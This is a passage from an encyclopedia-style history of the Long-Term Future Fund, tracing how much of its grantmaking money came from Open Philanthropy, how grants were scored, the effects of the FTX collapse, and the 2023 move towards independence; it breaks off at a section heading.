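# The Long-Term Future Fund's reliance on Open Philanthropy money and its search for independent donors, 2017 to 2026

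## The fund, its largest backer and how money passed between them

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, chiefly from artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of fund managers chose the recipients. The fund opened in 2017 and announced its closure in August 2026. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, a notice on the fund's old web page, points visitors to a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder of the same kind of work, once provided a large part of the LTFF's money.

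Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or $34,600 on average. In a 2023 appeal to donors, fund manager Linchuan Zhang picked out some typical recipients (Linch, 2023). David Krueger received $200,000 for computing and stipends at a new University of Cambridge group working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Daniel Filan received $23,544 to make 12 more episodes of a podcast on AI risk.

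### The organisations

The LTFF was one of four funds within EA Funds, which handled operations for all four. EA Funds came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In 2022 EA Funds paid out roughly $35 million, which Linch broke down as $12 million from the LTFF, $13 million from the EA Infrastructure Fund, $6.4 million from the Animal Welfare Fund and $4.8 million from the Global Health and Development Fund.

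The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) was the LTFF's sister fund. It paid for work to maintain and grow the effective altruism community, such as podcasts, organising Spanish-speaking members, and a short introductory book in Czech. The two funds are easy to confuse because Open Philanthropy often supported both with a single grant, but the EAIF depended on that support far more than the LTFF did.

EA Funds was a project of Effective Ventures, a charity that also hosted the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and had no separate legal existence. When Effective Ventures began to wind down, EA Funds and CEA decided to merge and leave it, with a target date of July 2025, as Caleb, Zach and Oscar explained in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. Effective Ventures, and later CEA, therefore held the LTFF's money and was legally responsible for its grants.

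Open Philanthropy researched causes and recommended grants to wealthy donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Open Philanthropy, which Tuna and Moskovitz helped to found. A single grant to EA Funds can therefore appear in both organisations' public listings, as money that Open Philanthropy "recommended" and Good Ventures awarded.

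Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. The LTFF's entire payout for 2022 was about 0.3% of that. Coefficient Giving now advises other donors too, though GiveWell, the charity evaluator where it began, still describes Good Ventures as Coefficient Giving's largest funder. Nearly all of the LTFF's dealings with the organisation took place under the older name.

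### The path of an application

In 2023 the fund published a set of invented grants, modelled on real applications, to show donors what their money would fund. One was a $7,500 grant for a physics PhD student who wanted to spend four months moving into AI safety.

A student seeking a grant would have started with an online form. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* invites requests for $1,000 to $500,000 at any time of year, on a form that takes less than an hour to complete. Applicants didn't need an introduction or the backing of a registered charity. Linch thought the open form was critical to the fund's work because it brought in projects that other funders never saw.

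The fund's chair then assigned the application to one fund manager, called the principal investigator. Most managers worked part-time and held day jobs in the fields they funded. The 2023 team included a doctoral student in AI safety, a researcher working on safety standards for AI companies and the head of the company behind the discussion site LessWrong. EA Funds paid $60 an hour, though many managers volunteered. One manager estimated that the whole fund's labour amounted to about 1.5 full-time posts, in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session that Zhang (2023) hosted.

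The principal investigator weighed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores, but it is less clear how often they did. One manager told Zhang's audience that a single person evaluated the vast majority of applications and the chair then did a quick check. According to another answer, two or three people normally rated each application, with more for large grants and close calls. The two accounts are consistent if the chair counts as a rater, in which case most applications had one full reading and one brief one.

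The fund approved an application if its average score passed a threshold. This was the LTFF's working version of a funding bar, meaning the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. The bar moved with the bank balance. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, the threshold stood at 2.0 before November 2022, at 2.5 from then until July 2023, and at 2.9 later that summer, when money was short. An application that averaged 2.7 would have succeeded in June 2023 and failed a couple of months later on exactly the same merits. (The physics student would have passed either way, since the fund placed that example among the projects it would support on as little as $1 million for six months.)

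Managers used the scores mainly as a rough way to express how likely a project was to reach the threshold, and did not explicitly estimate cost-effectiveness. The scores carried little information well above or well below the threshold.

Formally, the fund's managers only recommended grants. The legal host carried out due diligence, handled the paperwork and paid the recipient. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for a response, but by September 2023 slow cases had raised the average wait to about two months.

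The host probably seldom overturned a decision. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund that scored applications in the same way, reports that almost all approved applications pass the host's check. The host probably had more influence than this suggests, because managers anticipated its limits. One manager pointed out in 2023 that a project of Effective Ventures might not be allowed to fund political work on legislation. In *Closing the LTFF*, the announcement of August 2026, one of the people who ran the LTFF wrote of "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy were the most difficult legally. The host's circumstances could also affect which applications were handled first. After a pause in grantmaking in 2025, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*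 said that registered charities would come first, for operational reasons, and that individuals should expect a longer wait.

### Gifts, regranting and operating costs

The student's $7,500 might have come from a software engineer's monthly donation or from Good Ventures, because the fund pooled both kinds of money. The people who processed the grant were paid from a separate pool.

Individual gifts came from members of the public, and in 2023 all of this money went to grantees, because the fund raised its running costs separately and privately. Some gifts came indirectly through the Risks and Resilience Fund, another pooled fund. From 2023 that fund relied on the LTFF and one other grantmaker to allocate its money, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, so its donors were also backing the LTFF's choices. Individual donors had almost no influence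 over particular grants. Managers often did not know what donors wanted, and sometimes did not know who they were. One manager saw this as an advantage, because managers could not give in to preferences they did not know about.

Institutions, by contrast, gave money for regranting, which means the funder chooses another grantmaker and that grantmaker chooses the final recipients. In February 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $7.783 million over two years for the LTFF and the EAIF to regrant, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* entry for that month. Coefficient Giving still says its support for other regrantors funds giving that looks better than its own "cost-effectiveness bar". The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on long-term risks, had also given the LTFF money to regrant, so not all the money from outside Open Philanthropy came from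 small donors.

EA Funds spent about $700,000 a year on operating costs such as salaries, payments to managers, legal work and technology. This was 2% of what it paid out, and typically 60% to 80% of this spending went to the operations team at Effective Ventures. Institutions covered these costs with dedicated grants. Open Philanthropy gave $573,000, mainly for the salaries of staff who worked on technology and grant logistics, in a grant that Good Ventures dates to August 2022. A year later Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds (posting as calebp), reported in *EA Funds organisational update* that Open Philanthropy had covered the entire operations budget over the previous year.

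The "share from Open Philanthropy" depends on which of these sums are counted. If a fund receives $6 million in gifts from other donors and $4 million for regranting from one institution, which also pays the fund's $500,000 of running costs, that institution supplies 40% of the grant money, 43% of all the money and 100% of the running costs. In 2025 the LTFF came close to a simpler case, in which the institution pays running costs but funds no grants. Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $602,000 for operating costs that January, according to Good Ventures' *EA Funds* entry, and a few months later Caleb and colleagues stated that Open Philanthropy did not fund EA Funds' grantmaking at all.

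The public listings rarely show how much of each grant was for the LTFF. Good Ventures listed $3.15 million in February 2023, of which $150,000 was for operations and the rest was for the LTFF and the EAIF to regrant, but the listing does not give each fund's share. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* entries for two later awards, $3.37 million in May 2023 and $5.03 million in December, combine regranting and operations for both funds without a breakdown. Another $4.929 million went to "Effective Altruism Funds", but Open Philanthropy intended all of it for the EAIF.

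The sum of these awards greatly overstates Open Philanthropy's support for the LTFF. EA Funds' own figures are a better guide, and they show that Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's funding and 84% of the EAIF's in 2022.

### What a second funder adds

Suppose a donor in 2022 trusted the LTFF's judgement more than Open Philanthropy's and gave the fund $1,000. If Open Philanthropy responded by making its next grant to the fund $1,000 smaller, the LTFF would gain nothing, and Open Philanthropy would have another $1,000 for projects it chose itself. Fungibility is the extent to which a donation frees another funder's money for other uses instead of adding to the fund. Linch acknowledged that under the old arrangement an extra dollar raised could mean a dollar less from Open Philanthropy.

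In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a donation match. It promised to give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds.

A second funder can be useful even if the first pays for much of it. Somebody has to read hundreds of applications for sums too small for a multi-billion-dollar funder to process easily, and that work has value even if the two funders agree about everything. In an advertisement for a full-time chair, the Long-Term Future Fund also presented itself as allowing "(some) worldview diversification away from Open Phil". Linch argued that small projects could disagree with Open Philanthropy more freely if they had somewhere else to apply.

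Money alone can buy the extra labour. For the other benefits, the LTFF also needed managers willing to back projects that Open Philanthropy would have turned down, and funding that would continue if they did.

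## 2017 to 2021: a small fund supported mainly by individual donors

The LTFF began with a single manager, Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy. According to Giving What We Can's *Introducing EA Funds*, he was a Program Officer there, a job that involves finding and recommending grants, and had advised a large private donor for several years. He also ran the EA Community Fund, which later became the EAIF.

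The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which set up EA Funds, chose Beckstead partly because of his job. Its early proposal, *Introducing the EA Funds*, named managers for four funds, all of them staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. CEA wrote that this was "not a coincidence", since it respected those two organisations' evaluations the most. In the February 2017 launch announcement, *EA Funds beta launch*, Vaughan (2017) also acknowledged comments from Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

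EA Funds' *Why donate to Effective Altruism Funds?* gave several reasons for donors not to leave the whole field to Open Philanthropy. The fund managers would treat donations as an addition to what Open Philanthropy already spent on a cause. They could also support unusual, risky or urgent projects, including some that might have harmed Open Philanthropy's reputation. EA Funds considered it "a very good worst-case-scenario" if donations merely displaced Open Philanthropy's money. This was a fair point for donors who trusted Open Philanthropy to spend the freed money well, but not for those who wanted an alternative to its judgment.

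### The complaints of 2018

In its first couple of months the LTFF took in about $118,000. It made one grant, of $14,838, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new organisation that gave practical help to researchers. More than a year later this was still the fund's only grant. Donations had grown, helped by a boom in cryptocurrency prices, and in July 2018 one critic put the unspent balance at over $1 million.

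Critics objected that the money sat in cash for long periods, that nobody had published a schedule for spending it and that the website was out of date. They also disagreed with Beckstead about the fund's purpose. Its page had described him to donors as likely to continue funding newer organisations. In April 2018 he wrote that he would make grants about once a year, mostly to organisations he already knew, and that he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals from small new projects. He later conceded that "likely" had been too strong.

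Beckstead spent the balance that summer on four grants totaling about $917,000. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists $488,994 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, and $174,021 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. CEA received $162,537, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours received $91,450.

These were among the best-known organisations in effective altruism, and several donors said they could have picked them a year sooner without help. CEA ran the fund and had Beckstead as a trustee, which it had disclosed from the start. Open Philanthropy had also recently given $3.75 million to MIRI and $2.7 million to CEA, after Beckstead investigated each grant.

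Beckstead had already asked to leave. In a statement in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds an update from CEA* (2018), he explained that he was originally meant to fund projects he liked but couldn't support through Open Philanthropy, his employer. He had found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's spending in the area had grown quickly. He still wanted larger grants for effective altruism and catastrophic risk work than he could get from Open Philanthropy, and this was a large part of his reason for the July grants.

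Beckstead's experience suggests that a manager who can draw on Open Philanthropy's budget will have little use for a second, smaller one. It is weaker evidence that good projects outside Open Philanthropy's reach were scarce, because he had hardly any time to look for them. He thought his successors should be people who had no other way to make most of their grants.

CEA had come to a similar view. It had expected the managers to easily find projects that their employers would hesitate to fund but that were as good as their employers' grants, and it admitted that this had not always happened. It had also become more worried that hiring only from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell led to a narrow range of views. On the delays, CEA said it had moved staff to other projects early in 2018 and regretted not telling donors. It also corrected the published balances, which had included promised gifts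 that never arrived, some from people who were only testing the website, so the critic's figure of over $1 million was probably a little high.

In October 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replaced Beckstead with a committee. *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named Matt Fallshaw, a company founder who spent part of his time at MIRI, as chair, alongside Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. CEA hoped that a team would put more work into each grant, know more potential applicants and bring a wider range of perspectives. The fund would make grants three times a year, in November, February and June. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, so the fund kept a weaker link to Open Philanthropy.

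### Half a million dollars a round

In its first round, the committee gave $95,500 to four grantees, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), after a hurried application process that left some of the available money unspent.

The next round was much larger. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announced grants of $923,150 in April 2019, but CEA did not approve two of them. One was $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction, to winners of mathematics olympiads. The other, $20,000 for work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) gives the final total as $875,150. Asya Bergal, who later chaired the fund, counted 91 applications and 13 grants in that round. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists another 13 grants, worth $415,697, made that August.

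Over 2019 and 2020 the fund gave away an average of about $500,000 a round, or $1.5 million a year, Bergal said in a public question session in December 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Her other figures imply that donors had given about $1.2 million so far that year, and the fund had $315,000 left. It was spending donations about as fast as they arrived. Bergal guessed that it could use $2 million over the following year without lowering its standards.

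### What the managers thought they were for

All but one of the grants in November 2020 went to individuals, and a reader at the question session asked why. Habryka replied that without the LTFF there would be "a pretty big hole" in the funding available to people starting something new. He said Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Private donors were often reluctant to support individuals or very young organisations, because gifts to anyone without charitable status were not tax-deductible. CEA's legal and administrative arrangements solved the tax problem, and the managers knew enough people in the field to get references quickly for an applicant with no track record.

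Adam Gleave, another manager, gave organisations' limited capacity to take on staff as a reason for funding individuals. He thought most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while training new staff properly, but interest in the field was growing much faster. A grant could keep a promising researcher working for a year or so until an organisation had room. Gleave expected the share of grants going to individuals to fall as the organisations caught up.

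Habryka pointed out that supporting three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have taken almost the fund's whole budget. He also doubted that the managers could evaluate an organisation of that size well enough to justify funding it every year. Without Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he said, much more of the LTFF's money would have gone to established organisations. The fund had specialised in projects that larger funders did not support, including the small new ones that Beckstead had been too busy to read about. Its grants therefore looked very different from Open Philanthropy's, but an Open Philanthropy officer with time to read the same applications might have chosen many of the same people.

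### The idea of a more mainstream fund

Some donors disliked this specialisation. They wanted to help protect the long-term future, but they could not easily judge a grant to an unknown researcher and had to trust the managers' judgement. At the same session Jonas Vollmer, who by then ran EA Funds, suggested a second fund for these donors. It would be "more 'mainstream'" than the LTFF and might give to most of the established institutes in the field.

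Vollmer warned that the new fund's money would be highly fungible with Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy already supported many of these institutes and could reduce its own grants to them as the new fund's money arrived. A $20,000 grant to a student whom Open Philanthropy would never have considered avoids or greatly reduces this problem.

Vollmer still thought the second fund could be useful for introducing donors to the cause. One participant liked the idea but worried that it would be "disingenuous and manipulative" to invite people to choose a fund if their choice made no difference to who got the money. Another replied that EA Funds could tell donors that their gifts would free up Open Philanthropy's budget. Telling them this would have answered the ethical objection, but it would also have given them a good reason to keep their money or give it elsewhere.

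Vollmer was unsure that the LTFF needed to grow. He sketched a possible goal of $15 million a year by 2025, for projects "significantly better than Open Phil's last dollar", meaning better than the least valuable grant that Open Philanthropy would eventually make. But Open Philanthropy was expanding, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had started, and other grantmakers were active, so good projects might find money anyway. He thought EA Funds might do better to concentrate on something other than grantmaking. At the time, he thought the main obstacle to growth was the managers' limited time, more than a lack of donations.

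### Running short in 2021

Within four months the fund was short of money. Bergal became chair in March 2021 as part of a reorganisation. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021) described the reorganisation as a way to expand grantmaking capacity. A few days later Bergal appealed to donors in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (abergal, 2021). The fund had received 129 applications, rejected 33 after a quick look and expected to support 20 to 30 of the rest. This would cost $1.5 million to $2 million, three to four times as much as any of the previous five rounds, and use up most of the fund's balance.

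| | April 2019 | Early 2021, as Bergal forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 91 | 129 |
| Grants | 13 | 20 to 30 |
| Average request | about $50,000 | about $80,000 |
| Median request | about $25,000 | about $50,000 |
| Total awarded | $875,150 | $1.5 million to $2 million |

Bergal did not think the fund had accidentally lowered its standards, even though its membership and its way of discussing grants had both just changed. She had followed the old team's decisions closely and believed it would have made similar choices. She thought the main cause was the number of applications, and that their average quality had not risen much. Applicants were also asking for higher salaries and longer periods of support. Vollmer added that some of the growth came from EA Funds advertising much more than before.

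The round ended near the lower end of Bergal's range for it. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports 27 grants worth $1,650,795 since November, more than the $1.4 million the fund spent in all of 2020. It forecasts spending of $3 million to $8 million for 2021, compared with Bergal's March range of $4 million to $8 million. Even $3 million was about two and a half times what donors had given in the first eleven months of 2020.

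On 10 April an anonymous reader commented on Bergal's post, asking why Open Philanthropy didn't start giving the LTFF $1 million a year if the fund's projects were a better use of money than Open Philanthropy's own last dollar of spending. Bergal answered that the fund would "probably" approach larger institutions if the shortage continued, and that it had just asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for about $1 million. She did not say why Open Philanthropy was not already contributing. The exchange strongly suggests that Open Philanthropy was not a regular supporter of the LTFF at the time. Its two-year award for the LTFF and the EAIF came ten months later.

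### Money from Jaan Tallinn

The Survival and Flourishing Fund helps a few wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, decide where to give. Its advisers, called recommenders, each estimate how much good an additional dollar to each applicant would do at different levels of funding. The donors decide in a similar way how much to trust each recommender. Software then simulates many possible divisions of the money, and the donors settle the final amounts. The process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

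The LTFF had applied for $1 million to $1.5 million in the first round of 2021. It received $675,000 from Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) and the LTFF's own report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). Bergal named Open Philanthropy as her employer in the LTFF report. For the second round, *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,417,000 from Tallinn for the LTFF, the round's largest award.

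The two awards came to about $2.1 million, so one man's support in 2021 exceeded the LTFF's total spending in 2020. The fund still took gifts from the public, but a single large donor had become important to it before Open Philanthropy's regranting award arrived. This donor also had a connection to the fund through Habryka, who helped choose the LTFF's grants and was one of six recommenders in both rounds. The announcements do not show how he or anyone else rated the LTFF.

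The two funds also supported some of the same people. When the LTFF awarded $200,000 to David Krueger's research group at Cambridge in early 2021, its managers expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to want to support him too. The funds agreed that the first $120,000 of any award the Survival and Flourishing Fund made to Krueger would go back to the LTFF. Tallinn's awards in the first half of the year included $1 million for Krueger's group. Without the agreement, the LTFF's donors would have paid the full $200,000 even though Tallinn, a much richer donor, was about to fund the same work.

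## 2022 to mid-2023: how much Open Philanthropy paid, and who worked for both

Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the EAIF, the LTFF's sister fund, before making its earliest listed award for the LTFF in February 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, part of an online catalogue of grants, dates the EAIF award to October 2021. By the end of May 2023, Open Philanthropy had made five awards to EA Funds, totalling $19.8 million.

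| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 over two years | LTFF and EAIF | Regranting |
| August 2022 | $573,000 | EA Funds | Operating costs |
| September 2022 | $4,929,000 | EAIF only | Regranting |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | LTFF and EAIF | $3,000,000 for regranting, $150,000 for operating costs |
| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | LTFF and EAIF | Regranting and operating costs |

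The last two awards were separate, although their similar sizes and almost identical public descriptions make them easy to mistake for one award listed under two dates. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* (2023) describes the May money as following Open Philanthropy's February support. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023) describes the $5.03 million that Open Philanthropy awarded that December as following the May support.

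The table is probably complete. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* counts six grants to EA Funds besides the February 2022 grant. That matches the other four in the table plus the December 2023 award and a $602,000 operating grant in 2025.

Open Philanthropy made none of these awards to the LTFF alone. Each joint award consisted of two grants, perhaps one for each fund.

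The award dates don't reliably show when EA Funds received the money. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy still owed the UK charity hosting EA Funds £7.7 million that the charity had already recorded as income for its various projects, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023).

### Checking the 40%

Linch said that Open Philanthropy's share of funding in 2022 was 40% for the LTFF and 84% for the EAIF, but didn't give dollar amounts. Applying those shares to the $12 million the LTFF paid out that year and the $13 million the EAIF paid out gives roughly $4.8 million and $10.9 million, or about $15.7 million in total.

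The awards of February 2022, September 2022 and February 2023 also included $15.7 million for regranting. This matches the total of Linch's payout figures partly by luck. Linch rounded the payouts, so the true total could be between about $15 million and $16.5 million. The match also depends on counting all of a two-year award, plus $3 million that Open Philanthropy awarded after 2022.

Without that $3 million, the regranting awards came to $12.7 million. If the EAIF had received $10.9 million of this, the LTFF would have received $1.8 million, or 15% of what it paid out. So EA Funds may have counted the February 2023 money towards 2022. Or its percentages may be shares of the money each fund received during the year, not of what it paid out. If each fund received about a fifth less than it paid out, the percentages fit the 2022 awards alone, and the LTFF's part was about $3.9 million.

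The best estimate is therefore that about $4.8 million of Open Philanthropy's money reached the LTFF for 2022, though it could have been nearer $4 million. This is inferred from the percentages, because neither the grant listings nor the host's accounts give the amount.

On the $4.8 million estimate, the LTFF had about $7.2 million from other sources, roughly five times what it had spent in 2020, while the EAIF had about $2.1 million. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn, the LTFF would have had to shrink considerably, but the EAIF would have lost most of its budget.

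The table also supports Caleb Parikh's statement that Open Philanthropy had covered all of EA Funds' operating costs. The August 2022 grant and the operating part of the February 2023 award add up to $723,000, slightly more than a year's costs. If the LTFF accounted for half of these costs, counting them raises Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's 2022 funding only from 40% to about 42%. But this money mattered more than its size suggests, because EA Funds needed staff to distribute other donors' gifts as well as Open Philanthropy's.

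The accounts of Effective Ventures, the LTFF's host, don't show the LTFF's share. Effective Ventures once tracked the fund separately, and held £261,046 for it in July 2020. It then combined the balances of all four funds, apparently along with gifts meant for outside charities, into a single line called "EA Funds – Grantmaking". Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) lists spending of £39.7 million on that line. This is well above the $35 million the four funds paid out in calendar 2022, so the line must include other money or reflect a different pattern of spending.

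### How big the fund had become

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. Its spending had grown six- or sevenfold, while the average grant had shrunk slightly.

One reason was that Bergal had replaced the three annual rounds with the open application form, so projects that could not wait for a deadline could apply. The fund also accepted 30% of applications, up from 16% in 2020. Money was plentiful for most of 2022, and the fund had not yet raised its funding threshold.

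EA Funds staff gave three different figures for the fund's grantmaking at its peak. Linch put the LTFF's payout for 2022 at $12 million. In August 2023, Parikh told a reader that the fund had made about $10 million in grants the previous year. The 263 grants from March 2022 to March 2023 totaled $9.1 million.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of months. The March-to-March count leaves out January and February 2022, when money was easy to find, and includes the start of 2023, when it was not. This probably doesn't explain the whole $2.9 million gap. At the 2022 average of $1 million a month, the two missing months would account for only $2 million, even if the fund gave nothing in the two months that replaced them.

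The rest may come from the delay between approving a grant and paying it. A fund that approves a grant in December 2021 may not send the money until January 2022, and it may pay a year-long stipend in instalments. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) recorded £50.6 million in new grants committed and £48.5 million paid out in the year to June 2022, across all the projects it hosted with its American affiliate.

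The $12 million figure is the most useful for comparing the LTFF with its sister fund in 2022, because Linch reported both funds' payouts on the same basis. The $9.1 million figure better describes what the fund's managers decided, because it comes with a count of applications and grants. A total from the public grants database would be lower than either, because the fund no longer required every recipient to appear there.

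### Shared staff

Asya Bergal joined the LTFF in June 2020 and became its chair in February 2021, a few weeks before EA Funds announced the appointment. She started at Open Philanthropy in April 2021 and held both positions for more than two years. Max Daniel joined the EAIF in March 2021, became its chair in mid-2021 and joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. calebp gave these dates when he announced that both would step down.

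Both chairs already held their positions at EA Funds when Open Philanthropy hired them. Bergal had worked at Open Philanthropy for ten months when it made its first listed award to the LTFF.

At Open Philanthropy, Bergal and Daniel worked on the same team, which tried to build up the part of the effective altruism community concerned with the long-term future. Claire Zabel supervised them both. She was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, the LTFF's legal host, and regularly met Parikh to hear how EA Funds was doing and give advice. They discussed everyday problems as well as strategy.

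According to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, Zabel investigated the $500,000 award to the EAIF on Open Philanthropy's behalf. She was a trustee of the charity that received it at the time. The joint awards to the LTFF and the EAIF also came from the area of Open Philanthropy's work where she was a senior officer and both chairs worked.

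Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) acknowledged this connection in its accounts for the year to June 2023, which reported that Zabel had "significant influence over some of the funding decisions" that Open Philanthropy made about several of the charity's projects. Open Philanthropy gave the charity £39 million that year, or 64% of the grants and donations it received. The year before, it gave £38.3 million, or 69%. The accounts for that earlier year named Zabel as a trustee but did not list Open Philanthropy's money among transactions with related parties.

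So even if 60% of the LTFF's money came from elsewhere, the fund depended on a host that received most of its own income from Open Philanthropy. (Part of that income was the regranting money itself, so the two kinds of dependence overlap.)

Bergal had the most direct influence on the LTFF's grants. As chair, she was the second person to review most applications, so by 2023 one of the only two people who considered a typical application worked for Open Philanthropy. She was poorly placed to notice good projects that people at Open Philanthropy tended to overlook, though there is no evidence that she turned down projects because her employer would have disliked them.

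The LTFF also influenced Open Philanthropy. Reading the LTFF's applications gave Bergal a better sense of what people in the field wanted to do, which led her to press her team at Open Philanthropy to make grants faster and look into some areas sooner. Open Philanthropy therefore got some of the benefit of an open application form like the LTFF's without running one itself.

The other managers generally worked elsewhere, but some of their employers also relied on Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the company behind LessWrong. Lightcone received $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy in September 2022. Linchuan Zhang worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had received $2.7 million that March for work on AI governance. These managers did not report to Open Philanthropy, but they had reason to care about its opinion of them because it funded their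 employers.

EA Funds saved money by sharing staff with Open Philanthropy. People who worked for both volunteered their time to the funds, so the LTFF didn't have to pay its chair. The 40% figure doesn't include this volunteer work.

The arrangement may also have put some donors off. In a comment on Parikh's announcement, one long-time donor said both funds looked like a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures to give to their friends. The donor later added that this could be out of date, and that it might be unfair to treat the LTFF like the EAIF.

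### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable foundation had been paying for the FTX Future Fund, a large new grantmaker that supported much of the same work as Open Philanthropy and the LTFF. The Future Fund's team, including Nick Beckstead, the LTFF's first manager, resigned on 10 November after committing about $160 million in grants, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Those commitments were about 13 times what the LTFF paid out in 2022.

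People who had lost a grant or been hoping for one looked for money elsewhere, so the LTFF received more applications. Its decisions also became harder, because rejected applicants now had fewer other funders to turn to. At least one fund manager was too busy with the aftermath of the collapse to do much else. The fund was already struggling to keep up with the previous year's growth, and it became noticeably slower and less reliable.

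Open Philanthropy opened a special application form for the Future Fund's former grantees. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it said it would judge them by the same standard as everyone else and expected that standard to rise.

The LTFF raised its own funding bar the same month. Bergal set the new bar after estimating how much money remained across the whole field and what was going unfunded. This was sensible, but Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, now supplied a much bigger share of the remaining money, so its plans would affect the LTFF's bar even for grants that other donors paid for. Some projects therefore fell below both funders' bars at the same time, when their applicants most needed a second place to apply.

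The EAIF followed Open Philanthropy more directly. When EA Funds worked out how much the EAIF should spend in 2023, Linch started from the share of the EAIF's past grants that seemed to be above Open Philanthropy's bar for community projects. He had only brief input from Open Philanthropy on this and hadn't checked whether it agreed.

Donations fell as well. Parikh partly blamed the poor performance of cryptocurrencies and technology shares, which many donors held. Linch gave more weight to the collapse, partly because it had left other organisations working on the long-term future short of money and looking for donors too. By August 2023 calebp expected the LTFF to receive about $120,000 a month from the public.

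If the 40% figure applies to payouts, the fund covered about $600,000 a month of its payouts in 2022 from sources other than Open Philanthropy. That amount includes money from institutions and any savings the fund spent, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. But savings were shrinking too. The UK charity's balance for EA Funds' grantmaking, which covered all four funds, dropped from £10.4 million in June 2022 to £5 million a year later.

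The LTFF responded by putting on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had passed its bar, because it was unsure how much money it would have, according to a passage quoted under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. Some applicants did not know about the delay. One who had applied at the end of April wrote that they had emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. Someone from the fund apologised for missing the emails.

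The LTFF probably relied on Open Philanthropy more heavily in the first half of 2023 than in 2022, because it received fewer gifts from the public. If it received half of the May 2023 award, its share was nearly $1.7 million, about as much as the public would have given in 14 months at the rate Parikh expected.

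## August 2023: the decision to separate, and the reasons given

Open Philanthropy initiated the separation earlier in 2023, when its staff proposed steps to Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, to make his organisation more independent. They worked closely with him on the details, and Parikh, posting as calebp, announced the plan on 2 August. He wrote that since the FTX Future Fund shut down, he and Open Philanthropy had both become keener to build a grantmaker that was "legibly independent", meaning that outsiders could see that it was independent.

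Parikh also partly defended the old arrangement, saying that most of the LTFF's money had come from elsewhere and that Open Philanthropy's grants had carried few restrictions. Parikh added that Open Philanthropy as an organisation knew little about what the funds were doing, though the two fund chairs it employed, Asya Bergal and Max Daniel, knew a great deal about parts of it. If this is right, Open Philanthropy's influence came at least as much from shared staff as from conditions on its money.

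### What changed and what stayed the same

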